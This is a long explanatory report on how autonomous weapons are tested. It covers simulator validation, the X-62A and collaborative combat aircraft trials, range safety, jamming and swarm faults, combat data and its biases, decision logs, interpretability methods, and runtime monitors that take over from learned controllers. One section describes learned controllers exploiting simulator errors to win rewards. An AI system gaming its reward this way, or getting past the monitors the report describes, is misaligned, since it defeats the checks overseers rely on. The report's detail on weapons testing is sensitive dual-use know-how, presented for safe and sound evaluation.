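DOT&E describes a "critical need" to verify, validate and accredit simulations with live data. The most direct way is to pair live and simulated runs. After each of 12 live flights, for example, engineers could enter the recorded weather, light, flight path and tank position into the simulator and rerun the flight. Pairing helps because a change in light between flights affects both the live and simulated results, so much of its effect cancels out when engineers compare them.

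Suppose the simulated seeker recognises the tank an average of 200 metres farther away than the real seeker does, and the 12 differences have a standard deviation of 150 metres. The 95% confidence interval for the simulator's average error is then about 105 to 295 metres. The simulator overestimates the seeker's recognition range, perhaps because its programmers left out haze.

A simulator can also get the average right but misjudge how often the weapon fails. Suppose the real seeker recognises the tank at 2.6 kilometres in ten flights and at 0.8 kilometres in two, an average of 2.3. A simulator that gave 2.3 kilometres every time would match that average. But if the munition needs at least one kilometre to line up its dive, it fails in two of the 12 real flights and in none of the simulated ones.

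Testers therefore compare the whole distribution of results. One standard method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the shares of live and simulated runs that fall below each distance and finds the largest gap between them. In the example, all the simulated results fall below 2.4 kilometres but only two of the 12 live ones do, a gap of 83 percentage points. With 12 live flights and a very large number of simulated ones, a gap of more than about 38 points would occur by chance alone less than 5% of the time.

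A large error in the simulator can go undetected in 12 flights. If the simulator predicts failure in 5% of attacks and the true rate is 20%, there is a 27% chance that 12 flights will produce at most one failure, which would seem to agree with the simulator. The team should decide in advance how large an error it can accept, then fly enough trials to rule out a larger one. It also has to withhold the results of some flights from the engineers who adjust the simulator, just as a classifier needs an independent test set.

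Validation should end with a statement of the conditions under which the simulation is valid, such as dry weather, distances of 500 metres to three kilometres, and no jamming. The result of a simulated attack in rain would then be an unchecked prediction.

Simulation is most useful in conditions that live trials can't reproduce, so its predictions there are hard to check. DOT&E says the Joint Simulation Environment, a simulator for the F-35 fighter, made an adequate test of the aircraft possible because it ran scenarios with more enemy threats than testers could assemble in open air. Testers can check one simulated radar against a real one, and then two against a real pair, but predictions about dozens depend on the assumption that nothing new happens as the number grows. That assumption is reasonable for radars that operate separately and weaker for radars whose crews coordinate.

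*Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the Pentagon give developers and testers common, validated simulation tools, possibly including models of enemy threats. This would save programmes from repeating the same validation work, but a mistake in a shared threat model could mislead all of them. Someone would have to keep checking the model against new intelligence and live data.

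### Why learned controllers exploit simulator errors

Simulator errors are more harmful when engineers train a controller by reinforcement learning. The training software rewards whatever wins in the simulator, whether the win comes from a good tactic or a programming mistake. If a simulated aircraft loses too little speed in tight turns, training will favour tight turns, and the real aircraft will leave them slow and vulnerable to attack.

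The controller trains so much in simulation that it is likely to come to depend on the simulator's errors. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, a developer's account of its work on air combat, describes millions of simulated dogfights a day. Selecting the version of the controller with the best score makes the problem worse. Suppose 1,000 versions are equally good, but simulator errors shift their scores at random, with a standard deviation of five points. The highest-scoring version will on average appear about 16 points better than it is.

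One remedy is to vary the simulator's physics from run to run, so that the controller stops earning rewards for a manoeuvre that works only with one wrong value for drag or weight. The Department of Defense lists this technique, called domain randomisation, in its autonomy guidebook. Randomisation cannot correct for an effect that the programmers left out, such as the turbulence behind another aircraft. Testers can also run the finished controller in a second simulator that a different team built. A large drop in its score would suggest that it depends on errors in the first simulator.

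### The X-62A flights

The best-documented case of learned software moving from simulation to live flight is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Beginning in 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used dogfights as a test problem for AI in its Air Combat Evolution programme. AI agents beat human pilots in all five of the programme's simulated fights. But developers had not yet trained those agents to follow safety rules, including those meant to prevent damage to the aircraft (Defense News, 2024). The result is therefore weak evidence of how the agents would have done in a real F-16.

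Shield AI, one of the developers, tested its agents in software simulation and then in hardware-in-the-loop tests before any flight. It expected them to win more than 90% of fights when attacking and lose fewer than 10% when defending. The safety rules for live flights included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft.

DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Agents from four developers flew the X-62A against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot sat ready to take over. The programme had skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

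Shield AI reports that pilots on its early flights found that the agent closed in too aggressively before firing its gun, so engineers built a limit into its training that tied closing speed to distance. The company says precision and safety improved at once, but gives no figures.

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. The pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

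Between December 2022 and September 2023, the programme flew 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Engineers sometimes uploaded new software while the aircraft was in the air. Working this quickly was an achievement, but it meant that the flights did not all test the same system. Even if they had, 21 flights without a failure would show only that the system was at least about 87% reliable, at 95% confidence.

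Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the X-62A won, so outsiders can't check whether Shield AI's simulated win rates held up in the air. Hefron said the aim was to show that the team could test such agents safely. The published record supports him, but it doesn't show how the agents would perform in a war. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors and did not face jamming or uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore tested manoeuvring much more than discrimination.

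### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests have used uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force is developing collaborative combat aircraft, which are jet drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A began flight tests that October.

*Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026) describes how the YFQ-44A worked up to firing a missile. The aircraft first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling. The team then sent weapon commands over the data link in a simulated environment. In July 2026 the aircraft fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the missile was inert. The YFQ-42A later fired an AIM-120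 from an internal bay, also at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 1 December 2026).

These firings tested real aircraft and missiles and the link between them. But a digital target reflects no radar waves, so the trials could not show whether a missile's seeker would find an enemy aircraft. They also provide little evidence about autonomous target selection, because the Air Force requires a human operator to decide on every weapon release. The trials came too late to inform the first production contracts, which the Air Force awarded to both companies in June 2026.

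On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, without injuring anyone. The aircraft had been flying for about eight months by then. Ryan writes in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* that General Atomics traced the crash to the autopilot's calculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the company had designed this new autopilot for the prototype. A simulator that used the same wrong weight as the autopilot would not have revealed the error, so testers have good reason to take such values from an independent source.

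The Air Force has also started to use the drones in exercises. At Creech Air Force Base in July, YFQ-44As flew several sorties alongside crewed aircraft while operational testers collected data (Military Embedded Systems, 2026, *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise*). Much of that exercise concerned refuelling, loading and relaunching. In October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The Air Force also planned for the drones to join a larger exercise called Emerald Flag (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*). Unlike the X-62A programme, these trials have included weapon release and work with ordinary units. However, the Air Force has mostly announced milestones, which do not show how often the drones succeed.

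### Keeping a range safe

Before an ordinary missile test, safety staff calculate where the missile and its debris could land, then clear that area. They can predict the path fairly well because they know the target. An autonomous weapon chooses its path in flight, so safety staff have to allow for everywhere it could go.

A munition that flies at 30 metres per second for 30 minutes can travel 54 kilometres in any direction, so it could reach an area of about 9,200 square kilometres, roughly the size of Cyprus. Few test ranges are that large, so testers usually set a boundary and fit the munition with separate equipment that ends the flight if it crosses the boundary.

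The boundary has to lie some distance inside the cleared area. Suppose the equipment checks the munition's position every second and takes two more seconds to cut the engine. The munition could travel 90 metres in that time, and another 300 metres during the roughly ten seconds it takes to fall from a height of 500 metres. The team needs a margin of at least 390 metres, plus an allowance for wind and for errors in the measured position.

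The equipment that tracks the munition and ends its flight must not depend on the software under test. In a jamming trial, it also can't depend only on satellite navigation or the munition's ordinary radio link, since the test may disable both. The team could track the munition with the range's own radar and send the command to end the flight on a protected frequency. It could also set the munition to come down if it stops receiving a regular "continue" signal.

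Learned controllers require more preparation. In July 2023 the Air Force flew an XQ-58A, a large jet drone, under the control of agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas (2024) describe a hazard analysis done before the flight. Analysts using this method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, examine how each command in a system could cause harm if it came at the wrong time or not at all. For example, they would consider what happens if a command to turn back at the range boundary arrives late or relies on a wrong position. They can do this without knowing how the neural network chooses its actions.

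The Department of Defense notes that removing human control from a system moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. This does not mean that every old safety rule should stay. CNAS argues that the department should broaden its test-safety policies to make testing more efficient, because the risk to human life is different when an aircraft has no crew. The YFQ-42A crash supports this argument, because the same fault in a crewed prototype could have killed a pilot.

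Testing a vehicle without a crew removes the risk to people on board, but not to people nearby. In a US Navy test in 2025, an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Reuters, citing people familiar with the incident, reports that rescuers reached the captain, who declined medical attention. Testers could therefore accept a higher chance of losing an uncrewed vehicle over empty ground, while keeping strict limits on the risk to nearby crews and the public. Programmes could then fly earlier and more often, and those with cheap vehicles would benefit most.

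### Jamming, lost links and swarms

An enemy can jam the link to the operator, block satellite navigation, or send false navigation signals that make the weapon miscalculate its position. Testers need to try these attacks separately and together. A munition that loses satellite navigation might still find its way by comparing camera images with a map, but not if it needs the operator to confirm its position and the link is jammed too.

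Real jamming can spread beyond the test range and disrupt civilian aircraft and phones, so teams do much of their jamming testing in shielded rooms or feed the interference into the receiver through a cable. Both methods test the receiver well, but they do not reproduce how hills and buildings block some signals and reflect others. Teams have to test those effects in a smaller number of outdoor trials.

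The effect of a lost link depends on when it happens, so testers might cut the link to a semi-autonomous munition while it searches, just after the operator chooses a target, and during the final dive, for anywhere from two seconds to the rest of the flight. They also need to restore the link, because the radio might hold an attack order for 30 seconds and deliver it after a bus has stopped beside the target tank.

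Some faults in swarms appear only when enough drones fly together. Suppose each drone reports its position ten times a second on a shared radio channel, and each report takes two milliseconds. Fifty drones would fill the channel. With 60, some reports would never arrive and the drones would begin to steer by old positions. A trial with ten drones would not reveal this fault, because they would use only a fifth of the channel.

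The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of drones in a swarm. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and 100 drones form 4,950. If each pair has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous conflict during a flight, and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one conflict is about 0.4% with ten drones and 39% with 100.

Flying 100 real drones in every test would be expensive, so the Department of Defense recommends tests that mix live, virtual and constructive elements. Live elements are real people using real equipment, virtual elements are real people operating simulators, and constructive elements are computer-controlled forces. A team might fly ten real drones that receive reports from 90 simulated ones. The simulated drones add to the load on the planning software, but they don't fill the airspace or the radio channel. The team could create the missing radio traffic with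 90 transmitters on the ground. It would still need at least a few flights with all 100 real drones to check the mixed test's predictions.

### What the drone-boat trials found

The US Navy wants fleets of uncrewed boats that can move in swarms without human command. In July 2025 two such boats, one from Saronic and one from BlackSea Technologies, collided during a test off California. One stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, the other ran into its side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. A support boat had capsized a few weeks earlier.

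A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of those suppliers, but did not answer questions about the cause of the accidents or the pause. The public therefore does not know whether L3Harris's software was at fault.

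In April 2025 the Navy office buying the boats had praised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's vessels. A demonstration can show that software works in a chosen case without showing how often it fails in others, so the accidents do not contradict it. Nobody has published the number of hours or runs behind the demonstration or the two accidents, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from them. The accidents do show that faults can arise where one company's software connects to another's hardware, and testing each product separately would miss those faults.

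*New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of a black boat approaching a drifting grey one at high speed and hitting a wave. The footage doesn't show whether the black boat's sensors missed the grey boat, or whether they detected it but the software failed to steer away.

### The 2026 drone competitions

The largest recent US trials with published numbers come from the Drone Dominance Program, a $1.1 billion effort to buy more than 200,000 small attack drones. Companies compete in events called Gauntlets, where military operators fly their drones. Most public information is about drones that a person steers by video, so the results measure the operator and drone together. They are still a useful example of how trial results can mislead.

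| | Gauntlet I, from February 2026 | Gauntlet II, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Stationary targets at 2.5 to 10 km, and one in an urban area | Targets at 15 km or at close quarters |
| Night flights | Optional and unranked | Part of each run |
| Electronic warfare | No jamming in the long-range task | Separate lane |
| Published result for range | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 long-range platforms reached 15 km |

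Details of the first event come from Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*, and those of the second from ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order*. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that runs the programme, published the results for range.

The London company Skycutter won the first event with 99.3 points, about 12 more than the runner-up, Neros, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The scores included each company's industrial capacity and ratings from the soldiers who flew the drones, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* explains, so 99.3 is not the percentage of targets that Skycutter's drone hit.

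The reason for Skycutter's lead is also uncertain. Its drone is connected to the operator by a fibre-optic cable up to 20 kilometres long instead of a radio link, so radio jamming cannot break the connection. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) attributes the high score to this design and claims that competitors with radio links lost control under jamming. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Defense Daily's report that the long-range task took place without jamming. The cable may have helped in other ways, for example by keeping the picture clear behind hills, but the published scores are not enough to tell. The programme's manager, Travis Metz, told senators that the ranking was "a snapshot" of how the invited companies did in those missions.

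The second event was harder. Crews flew 1,858 sorties with 23 platforms from 19 companies, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit said that 11 platforms all reached 15 kilometres, whereas 24% of drones had reached ten kilometres in the first event.

That comparison mixes two units. A platform is a type of drone, and it may have needed only one successful flight to count. If each of the 11 types made ten attempts and reached the required distance in 24% of flights, each would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and there would be a 48% chance that all 11 did. The drones probably improved, since the companies had months to work on them and the distance was longer, but this figure alone can't show by how much.

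The event produced enough data to estimate reliability, with about 81 sorties per platform on average. At 95% confidence, 81 successes in a row would support a reliability of about 96%. Publishing the hits, misses and lost drones for each distance, by day and by night, would help buyers more than a ranking does. The Pentagon plans to order about 60,000 drones based on this event.

### Combat as a test

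Ukraine tests weapons in combat, against a real enemy that a test range can only imitate. In July 2025 Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, announced the Test in Ukraine scheme, under which foreign companies send weapons to the country, train its troops online and receive reports after units have used the weapons. Entrants in foreign competitions also draw on Ukrainian experience, and Skycutter won Gauntlet I with a Ukrainian-designed drone.

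As a test, front-line use has advantages that no exercise can match. Russian troops have every reason to find a weapon's weaknesses, and they change their jamming methods when the old ones stop working. Tired crews operate the weapon in mud and cold. A fault that would take a test team months to think of may appear within days, and engineers can send an update soon afterward.

Combat's weakness as a test is that it leaves a poor record. No test team placed the targets, and the only evidence may be the drone's own video, which stops at impact. The vehicle it hit could have been a decoy, or a wreck that its crew abandoned a week earlier, and anyone sent to check might be killed.

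The record also leaves out many failures, which creates survivor bias, a distortion that arises when the cases that leave evidence differ from those that don't. Suppose a unit launches 100 munitions. Forty hit the intended vehicle, five hit something else, and 55 are lost after jamming cuts their video. An analyst who studies only the complete recordings will see 40 correct hits out of 45, or 89%, when the true success rate is 40%. Engineers who rely on those recordings will focus on mistakes in aiming, although jamming caused most of the failures.

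Incentives can strengthen the bias. Ukraine gives its drone units points for hits that they confirm on video, and the units can spend the points on new equipment. This encourages them to save recordings of successful attacks but gives them little reason to document a drone that vanished. Sensible crews also wait for good weather and a clear target before launching, so even a complete record would overrepresent easier conditions.

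Some of this is fixable at low cost. Units can log every launch by serial number before the outcome is known, so that analysts have the correct number of launches. A second drone can film the target area before and after the attack. Analysts can investigate a random sample of launches in detail, including those in which the drone disappeared, instead of relying on whichever videos units send in.

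Discrimination is harder to test in live attacks, because testers learn that an autonomous weapon has chosen the wrong target only when it hits one. A safer method is to run the target-selection software while a person controls the weapon. The software records what it would have attacked, and analysts compare that with what the operator chose. This method collects data from real battlefield scenes. However, the operator's choice is an imperfect substitute for ground truth, since the operator sees much the same video as the software and may mistake the same lorry for a tank.

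## Recording internal decisions and enforcing limits at run time

Comparing a munition's choices with an operator's can show that they differ over a lorry, but not why. To find the cause, testers need a record of what happened inside the software. To guard against faults that nobody has found yet, engineers can add a separate component that overrides the weapon when it is about to break a set limit.

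### What a decision log records

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook uses the term "cognitive instrumentation" for recording a weapon's internal data. Engineers build recorders into the software to save the sensor readings, the weapon's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps that led to each decision. Testers can then tell whether a problem came from a coding error, a weak algorithm, a lack of training data or a faulty sensor.

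The tank-hunting munition's log should list timestamped detections, class scores and tracks, as well as the targets that the software compared and rejected. Testers check these entries against the ground truth from the range's own recorders, so the munition's clock must agree with the recorders' clocks. If the munition's clock is half a second out, a lorry moving at 20 metres per second will appear ten metres from its true position, and testers may match an entry to the wrong vehicle.

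Here is a log from an imaginary trial with one tank and one civilian lorry:

| Time | Munition's log | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Object A is a tank (score 0.94); object B is a lorry (0.81) | A is the lorry; B is the tank |
| 2 s | Chooses A, rejects B as civilian | The munition is heading for the lorry |
| 6 s | A and B pass each other; keeps following A | The label "A" has jumped to the tank |
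| 11 s | Hits A | The munition has hit the tank |

The munition classified both vehicles wrongly, but its tracking software then swapped their labels when the vehicles crossed, so the two errors cancelled out. A team that scores only the outcome would record a success and miss both errors, which it could find by checking the log. If labels swap in only one of every ten such crossings, the munition would hit the lorry in the other nine.

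Logging every image from a camera that takes 30 images a second, at two megabytes each, produces 108 gigabytes of data in a 30-minute flight. A munition that explodes also destroys its recorder, and its radio is probably too slow to send every image before impact. The team could transmit short summaries during live attacks and save complete data on flights where the munition breaks off its dive.

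The Institute for Defense Analyses' *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (2019) offers a way to decide what to record. The institute, a non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, starts with the argument testers want to make and works backwards to the evidence, the measurements and finally the recording equipment. For example, if officials want to claim that the munition does not attack civilian lorries, the recorder has to save scores for the vehicles the munition did not attack as well as for those it did.

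Testers also need the legal right to see the data. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) report in *Trustworthy Autonomy* that developers' proprietary concerns have turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. They recommend built-in recorders that also collect data during exercises and missions. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) includes activity logging in a checklist for people who write requirements for AI-enabled systems. The requirements stage is the right time to ask for logging, because the Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires operational testers to collect data on how a system perceives its surroundings and processes its logic. They will struggle to do that if the system was built without a recorder.

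### Finding the step that failed

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another study from the institute, divides a decision into perception, reasoning and selection. Perception turns sensor readings into a world model, the store of data that the rest of the software can use. Reasoning draws conclusions from the world model, such as where a vehicle will be in ten seconds. Selection picks an action.

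Testers can work through a failure in that order. Once they know the sensor was working, they compare the world model with ground truth. A lorry stored as a tank is a perception error. If the world model is right but the software predicts that a turning tank will drive straight on, the reasoning failed. If the prediction is also right but the munition attacks a less important target than its orders specify, the fault is in selection. The order matters because an early error can make every later step look wrong. A munition that has stored a lorry as a tank may reason and choose correctly from bad data, so rewriting its selection rules would not help.

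A world model can also be accurate but incomplete. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a car that might brake better on ice if its software stored the temperature. If the munition's world model includes vehicles but not people, it may attack a tank with a crowd beside it even though every entry in the model is correct. Better reasoning can't make up for the missing data, so engineers would need to add people to the world model and perhaps fit another sensor.

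Some failures can't be fully fixed. A radar that detects movement should easily find a fast vehicle, so if it misses one, engineers have a fault to fix. For slow vehicles, lowering the detection threshold reduces missed targets but increases false alarms from objects moving in the wind. The radar may be unable to distinguish a parked vehicle from its background, in which case the weapon's users have to accept the limitation or find another sensor.

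Diagnosing a failure depends heavily on internal data. Writing soon after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Sparrow and colleagues could only list possible causes. The car might have mistaken her for something harmless such as a plastic bag, misjudged her position, predicted that she would be out of the way in time, or left the braking to the safety driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software kept switching between classes such as vehicle and bicycle, and after each switch it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. The failure involved both perception and reasoning. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their three steps are not always clear.

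### Separating good decisions from luck

Scoring only outcomes can also penalise good decisions. A munition may identify a tank correctly and attack at the right moment, only for its fuse to fail. Forty trials might produce these results:

| | Hit the tank | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | 30 | 4 |
| Unsound decision | 5 | 1 |

The munition hit the tank in 35 trials and made a sound decision in 34, but the two results differed in nine trials. In four of these, the munition missed despite a sound decision, so the fuse or steering needs work. In the other five, it hit despite an unsound decision, so the decision software needs work.

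To fill in this table, testers have to judge each decision without using its result. They could restart a simulation from the moment of the decision and run it many times with different winds and target movements. Suppose the munition attacks a tank near a bus and hits only the tank. If 200 of 1,000 simulated repeats hit the bus, the attack had a 20% risk of hitting the bus, and the good result was partly luck.

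The team should run these repeats both from the munition's world model and from ground truth. If the munition had not detected the bus, the attack would look safe in the runs from its world model and dangerous in the runs from ground truth. This would show that the choice was reasonable given the stored data, and that engineers should look for the fault in perception.

Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Sparrow and colleagues found no theory for assessing the quality of decisions in general, as opposed to in a specific scenario. Porter and colleagues suggest starting with how people certify other people, then adding tests for abilities that examiners take for granted. A driving test for a 16-year-old can be short because the examiner can assume that the candidate has working perception and wants to stay alive, but testers can't assume anything similar about a munition.

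Porter and colleagues also want testers to write down a simple model of how the weapon decides, and then try to disprove it. Suppose the team thinks the munition recognises tanks by their shape, but it might be reacting to hot engines instead. In either case it would attack a tank with its engine running, so the team would need to test it on a tank with a cold engine, or a lorry with a heater under its bonnet, to tell the two explanations apart. If the results of many such tests fit the shape explanation, the team has some reason to expect similar behaviour in conditions it has not tried. A high accuracy score alone provides less reason, because it doesn't show which features the munition relies on.

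Software can help find informative test cases. Engineers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute built a simulation tool for an uncrewed vessel that starts with 1,000 runs and measures the vessel's perception and behavioural logic. When the tool finds a possible problem, it automatically creates more runs to investigate.

### What a neural network's internal data can show

Testers can compare a weapon's world model with ground truth only if the weapon has a world model that people can read. An end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into steering commands, may not have one. Testers can record the images, the commands and the numbers the network's internal units produce, but those numbers have no labels such as "lorry" or "distance". The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a car that might brake whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red, whatever the object's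 shape, because its network has learned the colour of stop signs.

Researchers look for such shortcuts with heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's output. One way to make a heat map is to cover one small patch of the image at a time and record how far the network's score for "tank" falls. If covering the gun barrel lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.90, and covering the trail in the sand behind the tank lowers it to 0.35, the network depends heavily on the trail.

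Heat maps can also fail to show a shortcut. Suppose the barrel and the trail are each enough for the network to recognise a tank. Covering either one leaves the score near 0.95, so the map highlights neither, even though covering both would lower the score to 0.10.

Some heat maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained values in image networks with random ones, which destroyed the networks' ability to recognise objects. Some popular methods still produced very similar heat maps, while the maps from other methods changed as they should. A heat map that neatly outlines a tank is therefore weak evidence that the network used the tank to reach its decision, unless the method has passed a check of this kind.

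Testers can also use an internal probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers inside the network. They might label thousands of scenes by whether a person is standing near the tank, then test whether the probe can predict the label. If it is right 95% of the time, the network's internal numbers probably contain information about people. But, as with rare targets, high accuracy means little if most of the scenes have nobody near the tank. A large probe may also do much of the learning itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019, using language networks, that some probes scored well even on random labels.

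Even a good probe does not show that the network uses the information to steer. To find out, testers have to alter the network's internal numbers, or put a dummy beside the tank and repeat the flight, and see whether the steering changes. The dummy gives better evidence, because altered numbers may put the network in a state that no real scene would produce.

The Department of Defense's manual requires operational testers to evaluate interpretability, which it defines as the degree to which people can interpret a model's decisions. Testers should also check that an explanation is true, because an operator may find a heat map clear even when it is misleading.

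### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can limit what a learned controller does, even though testers may never fully explain it. A runtime monitor is a separate, simpler component that monitors the weapon in operation. A complex controller normally flies the weapon, while a simple fallback controller is on standby to do one or two things, such as stop and hover or turn back. Switching logic compares the weapon's position, speed and remaining time with set limits, and gives control to the fallback before the weapon crosses a limit. American F-16s have had a similar system since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, levels the wings and pulls up.

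The Department of Defense's guidebook describes the monitor as a deterministic "wrapper", which always gives the same response to the same input. The monitor can work with any controller that meets its interface requirements, so engineers can retrain the neural network without redesigning the monitor. The monitor also lets a team test riskier behaviour. The guidebook suggests that machine learning could help detect unusual behaviour, but a learned monitor would need much of the same testing as the controller it watches. A learned monitor would be useful for sending warnings, but it should not be the only protection.

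Engineers have to decide early what the fallback will do. Pomales's checklist for requirement writers includes defining how a system operates outside the safe bounds of its AI model. Hovering might be safe for a drone over a field but not for one running out of battery over a village.

### Stopping at a boundary

Suppose a small attack drone with rotors is following a vehicle at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area. The vehicle crosses the edge, and the complex controller keeps following it. The monitor has to act before the drone reaches the edge, as flight-termination equipment does on a test range. It checks the drone's position every 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.1 seconds to switch controllers, and the motors take 0.3 seconds more to start braking. The fallback controller then slows the drone by 4 metres per second every second.

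If v is the speed, t the total delay, a the braking rate and e the largest likely error in the measured position, the monitor needs this margin:

margin = vt + v² / (2a) + e

The drone covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres during the delay and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. With a position error of up to five metres, the margin is 65 metres.

At one check, the drone measures 66 metres to the edge, so the complex controller keeps control. At the next check it measures 64 metres, and the monitor starts switching to the fallback controller. The drone is 62 metres from the edge when the fallback takes over and 56 metres away when braking begins. It stops six metres from the edge by its own measurement. If it was five metres closer than it measured, it stops one metre inside the edge.

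Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 40 metres per second the margin rises to 225 metres. Wide margins reduce the space where the drone can operate. A 65-metre strip along each edge takes up 2.6% of a ten-kilometre square but 45% of a 500-metre square. A monitor that recalculates the margin continuously can free much of this space when the drone flies slowly, because the drone needs only about 11 metres at five metres per second.

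A fixed-wing munition can't stop in the air, so the margin it needs depends on how tightly it can turn. At 30 metres per second, with its wings banked at 30 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 159 metres. If it is heading straight for the edge when it starts to turn, it will get about 159 metres closer before it flies parallel to the edge. A tailwind of ten metres per second raises that distance to about 251 metres, because the wind keeps pushing the munition towards the edge as it turns. A margin calculated for still air could therefore be too small in wind.

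### Testing the monitor

The monitor has to work whatever the complex controller does, so testers can replace that controller with software designed to break the limits. This software might fly the drone toward an edge at full speed or into a corner, where turning away from one edge could take it across another. The guidebook recommends a test interface that lets testers change sensor readings, inject software faults and override the weapon's control algorithms. The team can run most of these tests in simulation and on the bench, then fly the worst cases with the range's own flight-termination equipment as a backup.

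Jamming can make the position error much larger. If the drone loses satellite navigation and its estimated position drifts by two metres per second, the error grows by 120 metres in a minute. A monitor that is still set for a five-metre error could let the drone cross the edge. Testers should check that the margin grows with the time since the last reliable position. A false navigation signal is harder to handle because the monitor and the controller may both accept it, so the monitor needs an independent measurement of position.

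A time limit also needs a margin for the dive itself. If a dive takes 20 seconds and the commander allows 30 minutes, the munition must not start a dive after 29 minutes and 40 seconds. Testers can present a target just before and just after that moment. They can also restart the munition's computer in flight to check that the timer does not reset.

An abort monitor cancels an attack when a set condition occurs, for example when the seeker loses its target or an operator orders a stop. A munition diving at 45 degrees and 60 metres per second, with half a second's delay and an upward turning acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, needs about 74 metres of height to level out. Below that height it can no longer climb away, so the abort can only disarm the warhead or steer the munition towards empty ground. Testers should trigger aborts at several heights and check that the munition responds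 correctly at each.

Testers also have to count needless interventions, because troops may switch off a monitor that keeps interrupting safe attacks. They should log every justified intervention too. If a drone stayed inside its area only because the monitor stopped it 15 times, the flight is evidence that the monitor works and that the complex controller does not reliably keep the drone inside its area.

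### What a proof can add

Even thousands of flights cover only some combinations of speed, direction and delay. Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design meets its specification in every case the specification covers. One method, model checking, uses software to search all the states of a finite model. Suppose a weapon has eight operating modes, four possible link conditions, three timer conditions and a warhead that is either armed or safe. These make 192 combinations, few enough for a computer to examine every change from one to another. The search might reveal that the weapon ignores an abort order if it arrives at the same instant as a firing command.

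Another method, theorem proving, suits quantities such as speed and distance. Engineers could try to prove that whenever the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge, the fallback can still stop the drone in time after the next check. With the 65-metre margin, the proof would fail because the formula assumes that the drone flies at a constant speed during the half-second delay, when a faulty controller might be accelerating it. If the drone starts at 20 metres per second and gains four metres per second every second, it reaches 22 metres per second, covers 10.5 metres during the delay and needs 60.5 metres to brake. With the position error, the margin has to be 76 metres. Test flights at a steady 20 metres per second would not have revealed the mistake.

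The corrected proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If a heavy payload reduces the braking rate from four to three metres per second squared, the drone could cross the edge by about 20 metres. Testers therefore need to measure braking, delay and position error in bad conditions. The Department of Defense also warns that formal verification is expensive, can require too much computation for very large systems, and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

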